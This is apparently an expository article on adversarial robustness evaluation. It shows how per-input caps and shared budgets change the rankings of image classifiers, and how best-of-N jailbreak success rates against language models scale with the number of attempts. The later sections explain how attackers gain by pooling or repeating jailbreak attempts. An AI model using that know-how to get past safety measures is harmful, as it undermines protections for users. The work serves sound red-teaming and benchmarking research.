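If the adversary can break k inputs of A under a cap of ε, then aₖ is at most ε. So is bₖ, which means the adversary can break at least k inputs of B. Under a shared budget, breaking k inputs of A uses at least a₁ + … + aₖ. The sum b₁ + … + bₖ is no larger, so the same budget is enough to break k inputs of B. The argument still works when every break cost is raised to the power p, so it holds for Wasserstein balls of every order. It also holds when a cap and a budget apply together, because the number of inputs the adversary can break is then the smaller of the numbers it could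 break under each limit alone.

This condition compares positions in the sorted lists, not the same input in both systems. For example, suppose the break costs on two images are 5 and 2 for A, and 1 and 4 for B. B is harder to break on the second image, but the sorted lists are (2, 5) for A and (1, 4) for B, so A is at least as safe under every limit.

If the sorted lists cross, some pair of caps will rank A and B in opposite orders, even though the shape of the limit stays the same. Where aₖ is higher than bₖ, a cap of bₖ lets the adversary break at least k inputs of B but fewer than k of A. Where aₖ is lower, a cap of aₖ lets the adversary break at least k inputs of A but fewer than k of B. The lists of the two ten-input systems cross after the fourth position.

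The condition for A to do at least as well as B is weaker with shared budgets. A does so under every total budget if the sum of its k lowest break costs is at least as high as B's for every k, even if some of A's costs are lower. For example, if the break costs are 3 and 3 for A and 1 and 4 for B, A's sums are 3 and 6 and B's are 1 and 5, so B does no better than A under any total budget. But a per-input cap of 3 lets the adversary break both of A's inputs and only one of B's.

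In practice, an evaluator records the smallest budget at which an attack broke each input and sorts these values, which may be higher than the true minimums. If the attack works poorly against one system, that system's whole list shifts upward, and the two systems' lists may appear not to cross when the lists of true minimums do.

### Average limits and total limits

Two papers seem to disagree about whether a shared budget or a per-input limit makes the adversary stronger. *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training* (Staib and Jegelka, 2017) proves that an adversary with a shared Wasserstein budget of ε is at least as strong as one with a per-input cap of ε. *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2008) calls the box, which limits each input separately, "overly conservative" and uses a shared budget as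 the milder alternative.

Both are right, because they measure the budget differently. Staib and Jegelka limit the average. An attack that moves every input by at most ε also moves them by at most ε on average, so the budget allows everything the cap allows. Xu and colleagues limit the total. If all the movements together add up to at most c, no single one can exceed c, so the cap allows everything the budget allows. For n inputs and the same number c,

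total of at most c ⊂ at most c on each input ⊂ average of at most c,

where ⊂ means that the set on the left lies inside the set on the right. An average of c is a total of nc, so the two shared budgets differ by a factor of n. On system A, a total of 2 lets the adversary break two inputs, a cap of 2 lets it break four, and an average of 2 lets it break five.

Xu and colleagues' result concerns the support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions. Each training sample x has a label y of +1 or −1, and the classifier assigns it the score w·x + b. The hinge loss of the sample is

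max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b)).

The hinge loss is zero when the sample lies on the correct side of the decision boundary with some room to spare, and otherwise it grows in proportion to the shortfall. Training minimizes the sum of the hinge losses plus a penalty c‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector w. The usual justification for the penalty is that it keeps the classifier simple and so prevents it from fitting accidents of the training data.

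Xu and colleagues derive the penalty from an adversary instead. The adversary may move the training samples by a total distance of up to c. Moving one sample by a distance e changes its score by at most e‖w‖, so it raises the hinge loss by at most e‖w‖. However the adversary divides its budget, the increases add up to at most c‖w‖. It can reach this maximum by using its whole budget to move one misclassified sample further onto the wrong side. If no straight line separates the two classes, every linear classifier misclassifies at least one sample, so the worst-case total loss is exactly the ordinary loss plus c‖w‖. Training against this adversary is then the same as training a standard support vector machine. If a line does separate the classes, c‖w‖ is only an upper bound on the increase.

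Under a cap of c, the adversary can instead move every sample by the full distance. The worst-case loss of each sample is

max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b) + c‖w‖),

so the extra term appears inside every sample's loss instead of once for the whole training set. Only samples that lie far enough on the correct side escape an increase. With m samples, the total may rise by as much as mc‖w‖, and Xu and colleagues object that this makes the penalty grow with the size of the training set.

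If a classifier has ‖w‖ = 1 and y(w·x + b) is −0.5, 0.5 and 3 for three samples, their hinge losses are 1.5, 0.5 and 0.

| Limit on the movements | Worst-case total loss |
|---|---|
| No movement | 2.0 |
| 0.6 in total | 2.6 |
| 0.6 on each sample | 3.2 |
| 0.6 on average (1.8 in total) | 3.8 |

The shared budget is milder than the cap in one row and harsher in another, although the same number, 0.6, describes all three limits.

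The hinge-loss adversary also allocates its budget very differently from one that maximizes the number of errors. It can put its whole budget into a sample that the classifier already gets wrong, which adds no new error. A worst-case loss under a shared budget can therefore rank systems differently from robust accuracy under the same budget. Le and colleagues prove that the two always agree only if the loss is a positive multiple of the error count plus a constant that may depend on the label, and the hinge loss does not have this form.

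### Matching the sizes

Calling a shared budget stronger or weaker than a per-input cap means little unless the size of each is specified. Researchers can match the sizes in several ways, each of which holds a different quantity equal.

An evaluator can match the average allowance by comparing a cap of ε per input with a total budget of nε across n inputs. This is natural for a Wasserstein ball, where both limits have the same radius, and in principle it gives both adversaries the same effort. But every attack allowed under the cap is also allowed under the shared budget, so robust accuracy cannot rise when the evaluator switches to the budget. Any fall shows how much the adversary gains on a given system by moving effort between inputs. It doesn't show that either limit is more realistic.

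Suppose a per-input cap and a shared budget are both set to c, so that the most an adversary can use on one input is the same. Every attack allowed under the budget is then also allowed under the cap, so the comparison favours the defender who faces the budget. On a large test set, the difference is extreme. With 10,000 images, a total of 8 pixel steps covers only one image that needs 8 steps, whereas a cap of 8 allows up to 8 steps on every image.

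One can also measure how far one adversary moves the samples on average and give the other adversary the same allowance. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) did this in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* to compare their training method with older ones that cap the distance for each input. Their adversary has no fixed budget. It moves each sample to maximize the loss minus a penalty proportional to the squared distance. After training, they calculated the average squared distance it had moved the samples and set ε² for the older methods to that value, so both adversaries had the same root-mean-square allowance. This still matches only averages, and the perturbations allowed under the cap are still a subset of those in the corresponding ball, but the value of ε comes from the adversary's measured behaviour instead of an arbitrary choice.

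In a robustness test, we can also measure how much of the effort allowed by a per-input cap the adversary needs. Against system A, a cap of 2 allows a total of 20, but the adversary needs only 4 to break the four easy inputs. A shared budget of 4 breaks the same four. For any single system, a shared budget equal to the effort needed gives the same robust accuracy as the cap. But this matching budget varies between systems, and for B it is zero.

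An evaluator can avoid this by picking a reference system and choosing a cap and a budget that are equally hard on it. With A as the reference, every total from 4 up to just below 14 matches a cap of 2, because both break four of A's inputs. Budgets in that range break between one and four of B's inputs, so B is never worse than A and the reversal disappears. If B's break costs were 2.1 instead of 3, the reversal would remain at a total of 13, which would break six of B's inputs and four of A's, while a cap of 2 would break none of B's. But a total of 4 would break only one of B's inputs, so the conclusion depends on which matching budget the evaluator picks.

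For random disturbances, probability gives a more principled way to match a per-input cap to a shared budget. Xu and colleagues define the budget as the smallest total that the disturbances stay within with a chosen probability, and one can choose a cap in the same way. Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski used similar reasoning in an investment example that compared three sets at the same 0.5% risk. This method doesn't carry over directly to red-teaming, because an adversary that selects its targets doesn't draw its effort from a known distribution.

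The problem also arises inside a single image, where an ℓ∞ limit caps the change to each pixel value and an ℓ2 limit sets a budget that the pixel values share. Bai and colleagues estimate that changing a third of the pixels in a CIFAR-10 image by 4/255 corresponds to an ℓ2 distance of about 1/2. RobustBench uses an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 and an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, and each allows some changes that the other forbids. Changing all 3,072 values in an image by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit. But the ℓ2 limit allows a single value to change by 127/255 if the others stay the same.

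An evaluator who has recorded how much budget each input took to break can report the number of broken inputs at every cap and every total budget, instead of choosing a single match. For systems A and B, this report would show that the ranking changes at a cap of 3 and at a total budget between 14 and 18. A reader with a particular attacker in mind could then check whether that attacker's limit is above or below those values.

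## How image classifiers rank under each rule

RobustBench ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under a per-input cap. *VanillaBench* (2026) calls RobustBench the most widely used standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness. The cap is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. On ImageNet, a dataset of larger photographs, the cap is 4/255.

Croce and colleagues try to keep weak attacks from distorting this ranking. They exclude classifiers that behave randomly or that solve an optimization problem for every picture, because these designs often make the usual attacks fail without making the classifier much more robust. AutoAttack also flags its own results when they may be unreliable, and RobustBench lists any lower accuracy that an outside attack achieves. Researchers had no such safeguards when they began testing the same networks with a shared budget.

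### The first attacks with a shared budget

In 2023, Bai and colleagues published an attack for Wasserstein limits of finite order. *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same four researchers, describes the attack as the first of its kind. Their experiments use order 2, which limits the root-mean-square movement over the whole test set.

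The attack extends projected gradient descent, a standard method for an adversary who knows the network's parameters. At each step, the adversary works out which small change to an image raises the network's loss fastest, makes that change, and pulls the image back if it has moved further than the cap allows. Under a cap, the adversary uses the same step size for every image. In the order-2 version, it takes larger steps on images whose loss responds more strongly, and when the root-mean-square movement exceeds the limit, it shrinks all the movements by the same factor.

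The choice of loss mattered a great deal. The usual one is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right label. It keeps rising after the network makes an error, so an adversary that maximizes it wastes budget on images the network already misclassifies. Bai and colleagues replaced it with ReDLR, which is zero on every misclassified image, and measured average accuracy over the RobustBench networks at a limit of 8/255.

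| Limit | Attack | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on each image | AutoAttack | 57.66% |
| Order 2 | Gradient attack with cross-entropy | 61.32% |
| Order 2 | Gradient attack with DLR, the loss that ReDLR corrects | 79.00% |
| Order 2 | Gradient attack with ReDLR | 45.46% |

True accuracy can't be higher at order 2 than under a cap of the same size, so the accuracies in the two middle rows are higher only because the attacks failed. An evaluator who had run only those attacks would have concluded that pooling the budget makes the adversary weaker.

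The ReDLR attack also changed how some networks rank. Under the cap, the March 2021 network that once topped the RobustBench ranking has an accuracy of 66.58%, compared with 58.63% for a much smaller network from the same year. At order 2, the smaller network was ahead, by 51.17% to 47.97%. The network with the highest accuracy under the cap, 70.69%, fell to 55.17% at order 2, behind two others at 59.34% and 56.67%. But all these order-2 figures come from a single attack, and a later attack was much more effective.

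### Finding nearby errors, then spending the budget

In the October 2026 revision of their paper, Le and colleagues first estimate how much each image must change before the network misclassifies it, then allocate the adversary's budget to cause the most misclassifications.

For each image that the network classifies correctly, the search takes the highest-scoring wrong labels (three on CIFAR-10). For each label, it moves the image in the direction that most favours that label over the right one, 2 pixel steps at a time and at most 16 times. If the network makes an error, the search halves the gap between the last correctly classified image and the first misclassified one eight times, which locates the error along that path to within about a hundredth of a pixel step. The search keeps the nearest error across all the labels.

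The second stage solves the knapsack problem described earlier. It also accepts errors that other attacks have found, so Le and colleagues could compare several searches under the same allocation.

On one CIFAR-10 network at order 2, accuracy was 46.71% under the original ReDLR attack. Refining that attack's errors by halving and then allocating the budget lowered it to 31.42%, and the new search lowered it to 25.19%. Under the cap, AutoAttack lowered accuracy further than the new search did, to 55.54% compared with 58.54%, but it took 104 minutes compared with 4.

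Le and colleagues tested 18 RobustBench networks (ten on CIFAR-10, four on CIFAR-100 and four on ImageNet) at orders 1, 2 and infinity. At order 2, the new search gave the lowest accuracy on 17 of them. On the other, a CIFAR-10 network without robust training, every attack reduced accuracy to zero.

On the other nine CIFAR-10 networks, the original ReDLR attack overstated accuracy by 12 to 25 percentage points. The error varied enough between networks that four pairs change places in the ranking under the new search. For example, a network by Wang and colleagues beats one by Cui and colleagues by 52.34% to 50.96% under the original attack, but loses by 34.73% to 35.17% under the new search. The 3-point reversal in the 2023 results could easily be an artefact of the same kind.

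### A network that moves from sixth place to second

The new results show a larger change in rank. The comparison below uses CIFAR-10 results from a table that Le and colleagues compiled to compare attacks, not networks. For each network, it gives the lowest accuracy across the five attacks they list. Each row lists the first author of the network's paper, then the network's depth and width.

| Network | Cap | Order 2 | Order 1 |
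|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson, 94-16 | 73.82% | 42.57% | 28.53% |
| Bartoldson, 82-8 | 71.72% | 39.47% | 25.74% |
| Wang, 70-16 | 70.84% | 38.32% | 24.87% |
| Cui, 28-10 | 67.84% | 35.17% | 22.12% |
| Wang, 28-10 | 67.46% | 34.73% | 21.74% |
| Xu, 28-10 | 65.84% | 40.76% | 27.69% |

The first five networks stay in the same order in every column. The last network ranks sixth of the ten under the cap and second at both finite orders. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained it with a method they call DyART, described in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*.

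Since each accuracy is only an upper bound, the change could come from a search that works badly on this one network. Ranking the networks separately with each attack is one way to check. The attacks in the table below are the new search, the minimum-margin attack (an older method), two gradient attacks with different losses, and the ReDLR attack. All five use Le and colleagues' second stage.

| Source of the errors | DyART's rank under the cap | At order 2 | At order 1 |
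|---|---|---|---|
| New search | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Minimum-margin attack | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Gradient attack, cross-entropy | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Gradient attack, DLR | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| ReDLR attack | 4 | 4 | 4 |

DyART's rank doesn't change with two of the five attacks, but both are weak against it under the cap, leaving its accuracy at 68.89% and 73.03%. The minimum-margin attack gives the lowest accuracy under the cap for all six networks, and with that attack alone DyART still rises from sixth to third and then second. Its sixth place under the cap also agrees with the AutoAttack results. Xu and colleagues report 63.89% for DyART, and Bai and colleagues list 67.31% for Wang's 28-10.

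DyART's second place at order 2 is less certain because it depends on the new search. Under the cap, that search overstates DyART's accuracy by 6.3 points compared with the best attack, but overstates the other five networks' accuracy by only about 2.3 points. The search evidently misses more nearby errors on DyART, so its estimates of DyART's break costs at order 2 are probably too high. DyART would lose second place if it fell 1.3 points relative to the smaller Bartoldson network.

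DyART's lead over the two other 28-10 networks is safer. It would have to lose 5.6 points relative to Cui's network to fall behind it, and it ranks ahead of both networks under all five attacks at orders 1 and 2. Under the cap, it ranks behind both with the best attack. The evidence that the ranking really reverses is fairly good for these three equal-sized networks, although a better search could still overturn that result.

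The training method may explain this. Standard adversarial training uses the same perturbation cap for every image. Xu and colleagues found that one round of it reduced the margin, the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification, for nearly 30% of the correctly classified images that an attack within 8/255 could break. DyART trains the model to increase margins directly. Its penalty shrinks exponentially as an image's margin grows and disappears at 16/255, so training prioritizes the most fragile images.

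If the smallest change that makes a classifier mislabel an image grows from 2 to 6 pixel steps, accuracy under a cap of 8 stays the same, because 6 is still within the cap. But an adversary with a shared budget has to use three times as much of it on that image at order 1, and nine times as much at order 2. This fits DyART's results, but neither group tested the explanation.

Xu and colleagues also compared eight training methods under five caps, using networks of the same size and no extra training data. DyART ranked first at 2, 4 and 8 pixel steps but fell behind an older method, TRADES, at 12 and 16. Standard adversarial training ranked second at 2 and 4, and sixth at 16. If each network's images are sorted by the smallest change that makes the network misclassify them, the resulting curves cross, so changing the cap alone can change the ranking.

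### Training against a shared budget

Bai and colleagues (2025) trained five RobustBench networks for up to 20 more passes each through the CIFAR-10 training images, against an order-2 adversary. The five ranked in the same order under both rules before this training, but afterwards the order within two pairs depended on the rule. Wang's 28-10 network, for instance, was ahead of Cui's under the cap (69.19% to 68.71%) but behind it at order 2 (55.93% to 58.02%).

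Whether the extra training helped also depends on the rule. Cui's network lost 2.2 points under the cap but gained 4.9 at order 2, and two other networks changed in the same directions. A developer using only RobustBench's measure would have rejected the new version of all three.

These gains need a stronger test, because Bai and colleagues measured them with a 20-step ReDLR attack after training the networks against nearly the same attack. A network can learn to resist one attack without its nearest errors moving further from the input. On the original Cui network, Le and colleagues' search lowered order-2 accuracy about 16 points further than a 50-step ReDLR attack did. That difference is more than three times the size of the gain.

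### Ranking by loss instead of errors

A ranking can also go wrong when the limit on the adversary stays the same and the evaluator compares worst-case losses instead of errors. Le and colleagues' first theorem, mentioned earlier, leaves essentially only the error count as a loss that always preserves the order. Their second theorem describes how badly other losses can fail. For cross-entropy and several similar losses, at every order and every positive limit, there are test data and two classifiers for which

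- the first classifier makes no errors under the worst attack,
- the second can be made to fail on almost everything, and
- the second still has the lower worst-case loss.

Average worst-case loss and robust accuracy can rank two classifiers in opposite orders. Suppose there are two labels and ten images, and no attack within the limit can change either classifier's probabilities. Classifier A gives the right label a probability of 0.501 on every image, so it is always right, with an average cross-entropy of 0.691. Classifier B gives the right label a probability of 0.499 on nine images and almost 1 on the tenth. It gets nine images wrong, but its average cross-entropy is only about 0.626 because its loss on the tenth is close to zero. B therefore ranks above A on worst-case loss, although A's robust accuracy is 100% and B's is 10%.

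This also happens with trained networks. Le and colleagues compared one CIFAR-10 network with eight others on the full test set, using the errors from their search. One of the eight had both higher robust accuracy and higher worst-case cross-entropy than the reference network at every order they tested. They also identified individual photographs that the network with the lower cross-entropy got wrong and the other got right. With ten classes, this can happen even when the two losses are far apart. A network that gives the right label a probability of 0.2 and every other label less is correct, with a loss of 1.61. A network that gives the right label 0.4 and a wrong one 0.5 is incorrect, but its loss is only 0.92.

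Cross-entropy can still help an adversary find errors. Le and colleagues recommend using such losses to search for errors, but counting errors when allocating the budget.

### What small image changes can show about other systems

The image experiments give good evidence that the choice of rule can reorder real systems, but they don't show that it usually does. Five of the six best CIFAR-10 networks kept their order, and the four ImageNet networks ranked the same under the cap and order 1. The sample is also unusual because developers mostly built these networks to do well under a cap. Xu and colleagues, for example, tuned every method in their comparison for the best accuracy at 8/255. Systems tuned for neither rule might change rank more or less often.

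A shared budget also weakens the original reason for the 8/255 limit, which was to keep a picture's true label the same. At order 2, the adversary made DyART misclassify about 53% of the test images by altering them. To use up its budget, it had to move those images by a root-mean-square distance of about 11 pixel steps. Some changes therefore exceeded 8 steps, so the limit no longer guarantees that the true label stays the same.

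Even within image recognition, Croce and colleagues call robustness to such small changes necessary but not sufficient. An attacker may instead rotate a picture or alter its colours, and networks may rank differently by how much of those changes it takes to fool them.

The adversary in these experiments knows the network's parameters, and its budget covers only the final change to each image, so it can search for the nearest error on every image before using any of the budget. Someone who sends prompts to a language model uses up attempts during the search itself. An evaluator therefore can't infer from the image results how much such an attacker would gain from pooling attempts, or which language models would change rank.

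## Number of attempts per prompt in language-model tests

Evaluators of language models usually allow up to N attempts at each prompt and report ASR@N, the share of prompts for which at least one attempt succeeds.

### Prompts with different success probabilities

If an attack on a prompt succeeds with probability p per attempt, the chance of at least one success in N independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For p = 0.01, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, put this chance at 1% for one attempt, about 60% for 90 and 98% for 400. The increase comes from making more attempts with the same attack.

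Prompts in a real test differ in how easily they yield. If K prompts have success probabilities p₁, …, p_K, the expected share that the attacker breaks is

ASR@N = 1 − [(1 − p₁)^N + … + (1 − p_K)^N] / K.

ASR@N is the expected share of prompts on which at least one of N attempts succeeds. When N is 1, it equals the average of the prompts' success probabilities. For larger N, it also depends on how those probabilities vary across prompts. For a given average, ASR@N is highest when all prompts have the same probability, because a second success on an easy prompt does not raise it.

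Suppose a tenth of the prompts break model A with probability 0.5 per attempt and the rest never break it, while every prompt breaks model B with probability 0.01 per attempt.

| Attempts per prompt | ASR of A | ASR of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 10 | 10.0% | 9.6% |
| 11 | 10.0% | 10.5% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% |
| 400 | 10% | 98% |

With one attempt per prompt, A looks five times worse than B, but with 100 attempts, B looks six times worse. The order reverses at the eleventh attempt.

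Measured results also show that the ranking of two defences can change with the number of attempts allowed per request. *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that a defence that stopped 99.8% of single attempts failed on 12 of 100 requests when the attacker had 100 attempts at each, while one that stopped only 95.6% failed on 10. If the second defence's failures had been spread evenly across requests, it would have failed on almost all 100, so most of the successful attempts must have been on a few requests. The ranking of attack methods can change too. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two methods against GPT-4.1-mini, and the one with the lower success rate at one attempt had the higher rate by the fifteenth.

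The spread of success rates across prompts can change while the average stays the same. Chouldechova and colleagues drew 49 answers to each of 100 harmful prompts from Llama 2 models, and repeated this at different levels of randomness. The average success rate of a single answer stayed near 20% except at the most random settings, but the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 answers rose with the randomness. Many prompts became less likely to succeed, while others went from almost no chance of success to a small one, which is enough when the attacker has 49 attempts.

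### Pooling the attempts

With 100 prompts and a cap of 100 attempts on each, an attacker can make up to 10,000 attempts. Against model B, it breaks about 63 prompts. If it stops working on a prompt once it succeeds, it uses about 6,300 attempts, and the cap prevents it from using the other 3,700 on the prompts it failed to break.

An attacker with a shared budget of 10,000 attempts can reassign attempts to prompts that are still unbroken. Each attempt still has a 1% chance of success, so with an unlimited supply of prompts, the attacker would break 100 on average, with a standard deviation of about 10. With only 100 prompts, the attacker can't break more than 100, so runs with fewer successes are no longer offset by runs with more, and the average falls to about 96.

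Pooling attempts across prompts doesn't help the attacker against model A. The ten prompts that can succeed do so within about 20 attempts in total, and all the other attempts go to prompts that never succeed. A shared budget therefore widens the gap between the models from 63 successful prompts versus 10 to 96 versus 10.

Unlike the adversary in the image experiments, this attacker knows nothing about the prompts in advance and gains only by stopping early.

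An attacker may also need only one success, on any prompt. Feng and colleagues consider one who picks a prompt at random for every attempt. The chance of at least one success in N attempts is then 1 − (1 − p̄)^N, where p̄ is the average success probability across prompts, so the spread of the probabilities no longer matters. With 100 attempts, this attacker has a 99.4% chance of success against A and a 63% chance against B. An attacker who picks one prompt at random and makes all 100 attempts on it has a 10% chance against A and a 63% chance against B. B is therefore safer against the first attacker and A against the second, even though the models, prompts and number of attempts are the same.

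### Predicting the rate at large N

Testing every prompt thousands of times is expensive, so evaluators would like to predict ASR@1,000 from far fewer attempts. Up to the number of attempts recorded, they don't need a model. If s of b recorded attempts at a prompt succeeded, one can calculate the chance that N attempts drawn at random from those b include a success:

1 − C(b − s, N) / C(b, N).

With two successes in 100 attempts, for example, the estimated chance of at least one success in N = 10 attempts is 19%. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* that this estimator is unbiased but requires at least N recorded attempts per prompt. Estimates for larger N require extrapolation.

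Extrapolating to more attempts by treating each observed success rate s/b as the prompt's true probability underestimates success on the hardest prompts. A prompt with a success probability of 0.005 has about a 61% chance of producing no successes in 100 attempts, and the evaluator would then predict no successes for any number of attempts. Yet 1,000 attempts would produce at least one success with a probability above 99%.

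Feng and colleagues instead estimate how the probabilities are distributed over all the prompts. They assume a Beta distribution, a flexible family on the range from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β, and an average of α/(α + β). They choose the parameters that make the observed numbers of successes most likely, which lets a prompt with no successes have a small positive probability. Averaging (1 − p)^N over this distribution gives the expected share of unbroken prompts:

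1 − ASR@N = Γ(α + β)Γ(β + N) / [Γ(β)Γ(α + β + N)] ≈ C·N^(−α),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions, and C is a constant that depends on α and β. For large N, the unbroken share therefore follows a power law, meaning that multiplying N by a given factor always divides the share by the same amount. If the evaluator has measured ASR@n at a smaller number n, the constant drops out:

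1 − ASR@N ≈ (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α.

For instance, if 25% of prompts survive 100 attempts and α is 0.37, about 25% × 0.43 = 10.7% should survive 1,000.

When α is small, the success rate rises slowly with more attempts. Halving the unbroken share takes four times as many attempts when α is 0.5, but 76 times as many when it is 0.16. Feng and colleagues write at one point that risk rises rapidly when α is small, but their formula implies the opposite. The two methods whose ranking reversed against GPT-4.1-mini had fitted values of 0.16 and 0.37. The method with the smaller α started higher but reached 75% at 1,000 attempts, while the other reached 93%.

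To test the predictions, Feng and colleagues combined three attack methods, two models and two judges, and made 10,000 attempts at each of 159 harmful requests. From random samples of 100 attempts per request, they predicted ASR@1,000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the method that treats observed rates as the true rates. They also inverted the formula to predict how many attempts would break 95% of the requests. In three cases, they predicted 466, 382 and 197 attempts, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

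The fitted distribution also gives a more realistic estimate of how much pooling helps. With α at 0.37 and β at 2.14, the values for the second method above, an attacker capped at 100 attempts per prompt breaks about 77% of prompts and uses only 34 attempts per prompt on average. After n failures at a prompt, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is α/(α + β + n), which falls from 15% at the start to 0.4% after 100 failures. The attacker therefore does best by always trying the unbroken prompt with the fewest failures. If it uses the leftover attempts this way, it can make about 520 attempts at each of the prompts that are hardest to break, and break about 88% of prompts in all. This gain of roughly 10 points is well below the 33 points on model B, because most of the leftover attempts go to prompts on which attempts rarely succeed.

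An evaluator's testing effort is also a shared budget. In simulations with a fixed total of 10,000 attempts, Feng and colleagues estimated α most precisely with about ten attempts at each of 1,000 prompts. Kazdan and colleagues propose giving more attempts to the prompts that have resisted so far. An attacker with 1,000 attempts will break an easy prompt whether each attempt has a 25% or 75% chance of success, so the difference doesn't affect the success rate at 1,000 attempts. For a simpler estimator, they derive an ideal allocation that gives most attempts to prompts with a success probability near 1/(2N), which is 0.0005 when predicting the rate at N = 1,000 attempts. An evaluator doesn't know these probabilities in advance, but can approximate the allocation as results come in. In their simulations, the method helped most when there were a few very hard prompts among many easy ones.

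All these predictions assume independent attempts, so they don't cover an attacker who learns from each failure. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude such attacks.

### Prompts that never yield

Under a Beta distribution, no prompt has a success probability of exactly zero, so the predicted ASR always approaches 100% in the end. Feng and colleagues note that some requests may be unbreakable for a given attack, for example because a filter always blocks them. If a share π of prompts never yields, the formula becomes

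ASR@N ≈ (1 − π) × (1 − C·N^(−α)),

and the rate levels off at 1 − π.

Prompts that never succeed can make a simple fit badly wrong. Suppose 10% of prompts never succeed and the other 90% have per-attempt success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. The share still unbroken after N attempts is then 0.9/(N + 1) + 0.1. An evaluator who knows only the values at 1 and 10 attempts might fit a power law by drawing a straight line through them on logarithmic axes.

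| Attempts per prompt | True unbroken share | Straight-line prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 55% |
| 10 | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| 100 | 10.9% | 6.0% |
| 1,000 | 10.1% | 2.0% |

At 1,000 attempts, the prediction is too low by a factor of five. Kazdan and colleagues explain that when a population mixes prompts that succeed within a few attempts with prompts that need many, the first group dominates the curve at small N and the second at large N, so a line fitted to the early data reflects the wrong group. They add that the points on the curve come from the same attempts and differ in precision, whereas ordinary regression treats them as independent and equally reliable.

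More data from the same range wouldn't fully solve this. If the stubborn tenth of prompts had a success probability of 0.0001 instead of zero, the unbroken share would be 10.8% instead of 10.9% at 100 attempts, but 3.7% instead of 10% at 10,000 attempts. Even 100 failures in a row on a single prompt don't rule out a success probability of nearly 3%.

The Beta assumption only roughly fits Feng and colleagues' own data. It passed their statistical checks in nine of the 12 combinations. They attribute the three failures to borderline values or to too many prompts on which attacks almost always or almost never succeeded. Prediction errors were still small for two of the three, but the third had the largest error of all, at 6 points.

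### Does the growth follow a power law?

If each attempt on a prompt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that N attempts all fail is (1 − p)^N, which falls exponentially with N. But in jailbreak tests on several leading models, the average of this chance over all prompts fell much more slowly, roughly as a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, attribute the slower decline to the hardest prompts. After N attempts, the attacker has broken nearly every prompt with a success probability far above 1/N and hardly any with one far below it, so the unbroken share is close to the share of prompts with a probability below 1/N. If the share of prompts with a probability below x is proportional to x^b for small x, the unbroken share falls roughly as N^(−b).

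Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a power law appears only if the probabilities have this shape near zero. This explains why Llama 3 8B was an exception, with an unbroken share that fell faster than any power law. Every prompt was broken within the available attempts, so no group of nearly unbreakable prompts slowed the decline.

Newer measurements are evidence against a fixed power law even where such a group exists. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, made 10,000 attempts at each of 400 harmful prompts on two small Qwen models. The exponent, which would stay constant under a power law, rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at some point between 100 and 1,000, with no sign of settling. Biroli's explanation is that the logarithms of the success probabilities roughly follow a bell curve, which puts fewer of the probabilities very close to zero than a Beta distribution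 does.

When Biroli extrapolated from 100 to 10,000 attempts, this model predicted the unbroken share to within a factor of about 1.2 on average, while the Beta model was off by a factor of 1.7 to 2. On the smaller Qwen model, the two were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts. Feng and colleagues had already found that their ASR predictions were more often too low than too high, as expected if the exponent keeps rising. But Biroli's attempts mostly relied on white-box access, and the fit used 30,000 answers per prompt, so it isn't an easy substitute for a prediction from 100 attempts. The evidence so far supports using the Beta model for predictions up to about ten times the tested number of attempts, but gives reason to distrust it at 100 times.

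Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, report a third pattern. The unbroken share followed a power law on a stronger model under attack, but on the weaker Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct it fell faster, in line with

C·N^(−ν)·e^(−μN).

In their account, μ is above zero when even the safest prompts have some minimum chance of an unsafe answer. Model B is an extreme case, with a minimum of 0.01 for every prompt.

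Biroli argues that the exponential part may come from the limited length of the prompt list. On any finite list of breakable prompts, the hardest prompt to break eventually dominates the average, which then declines exponentially as that prompt does. When Biroli repeated the calculation on random subsets, the decline became exponential later in larger subsets, as this explanation predicts. This is good evidence that the explanation holds for the Qwen data, but it doesn't show that the Llama result has the same cause. Halder and colleagues could test this by repeating their measurement with a much longer list of prompts.

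### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing success rates. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the two rates estimate quantities that are worth comparing. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate estimates its quantity accurately. Their analogy is a medical study that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. Recruiting more patients wouldn't fix the comparison, because the two figures measure survival over different periods.

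Success rates based on different numbers of attempts per prompt aren't directly comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a paper that reported success rates of 89% for a new attack method and 31% for an older one. The researchers took the most promising of 392 answers to each prompt for the new method, but generated only one answer per prompt for the older method. Even a prompt with a 0.01 probability of success on each attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that the new method is more effective. A fairer test would also give the older method 392 attempts per prompt.

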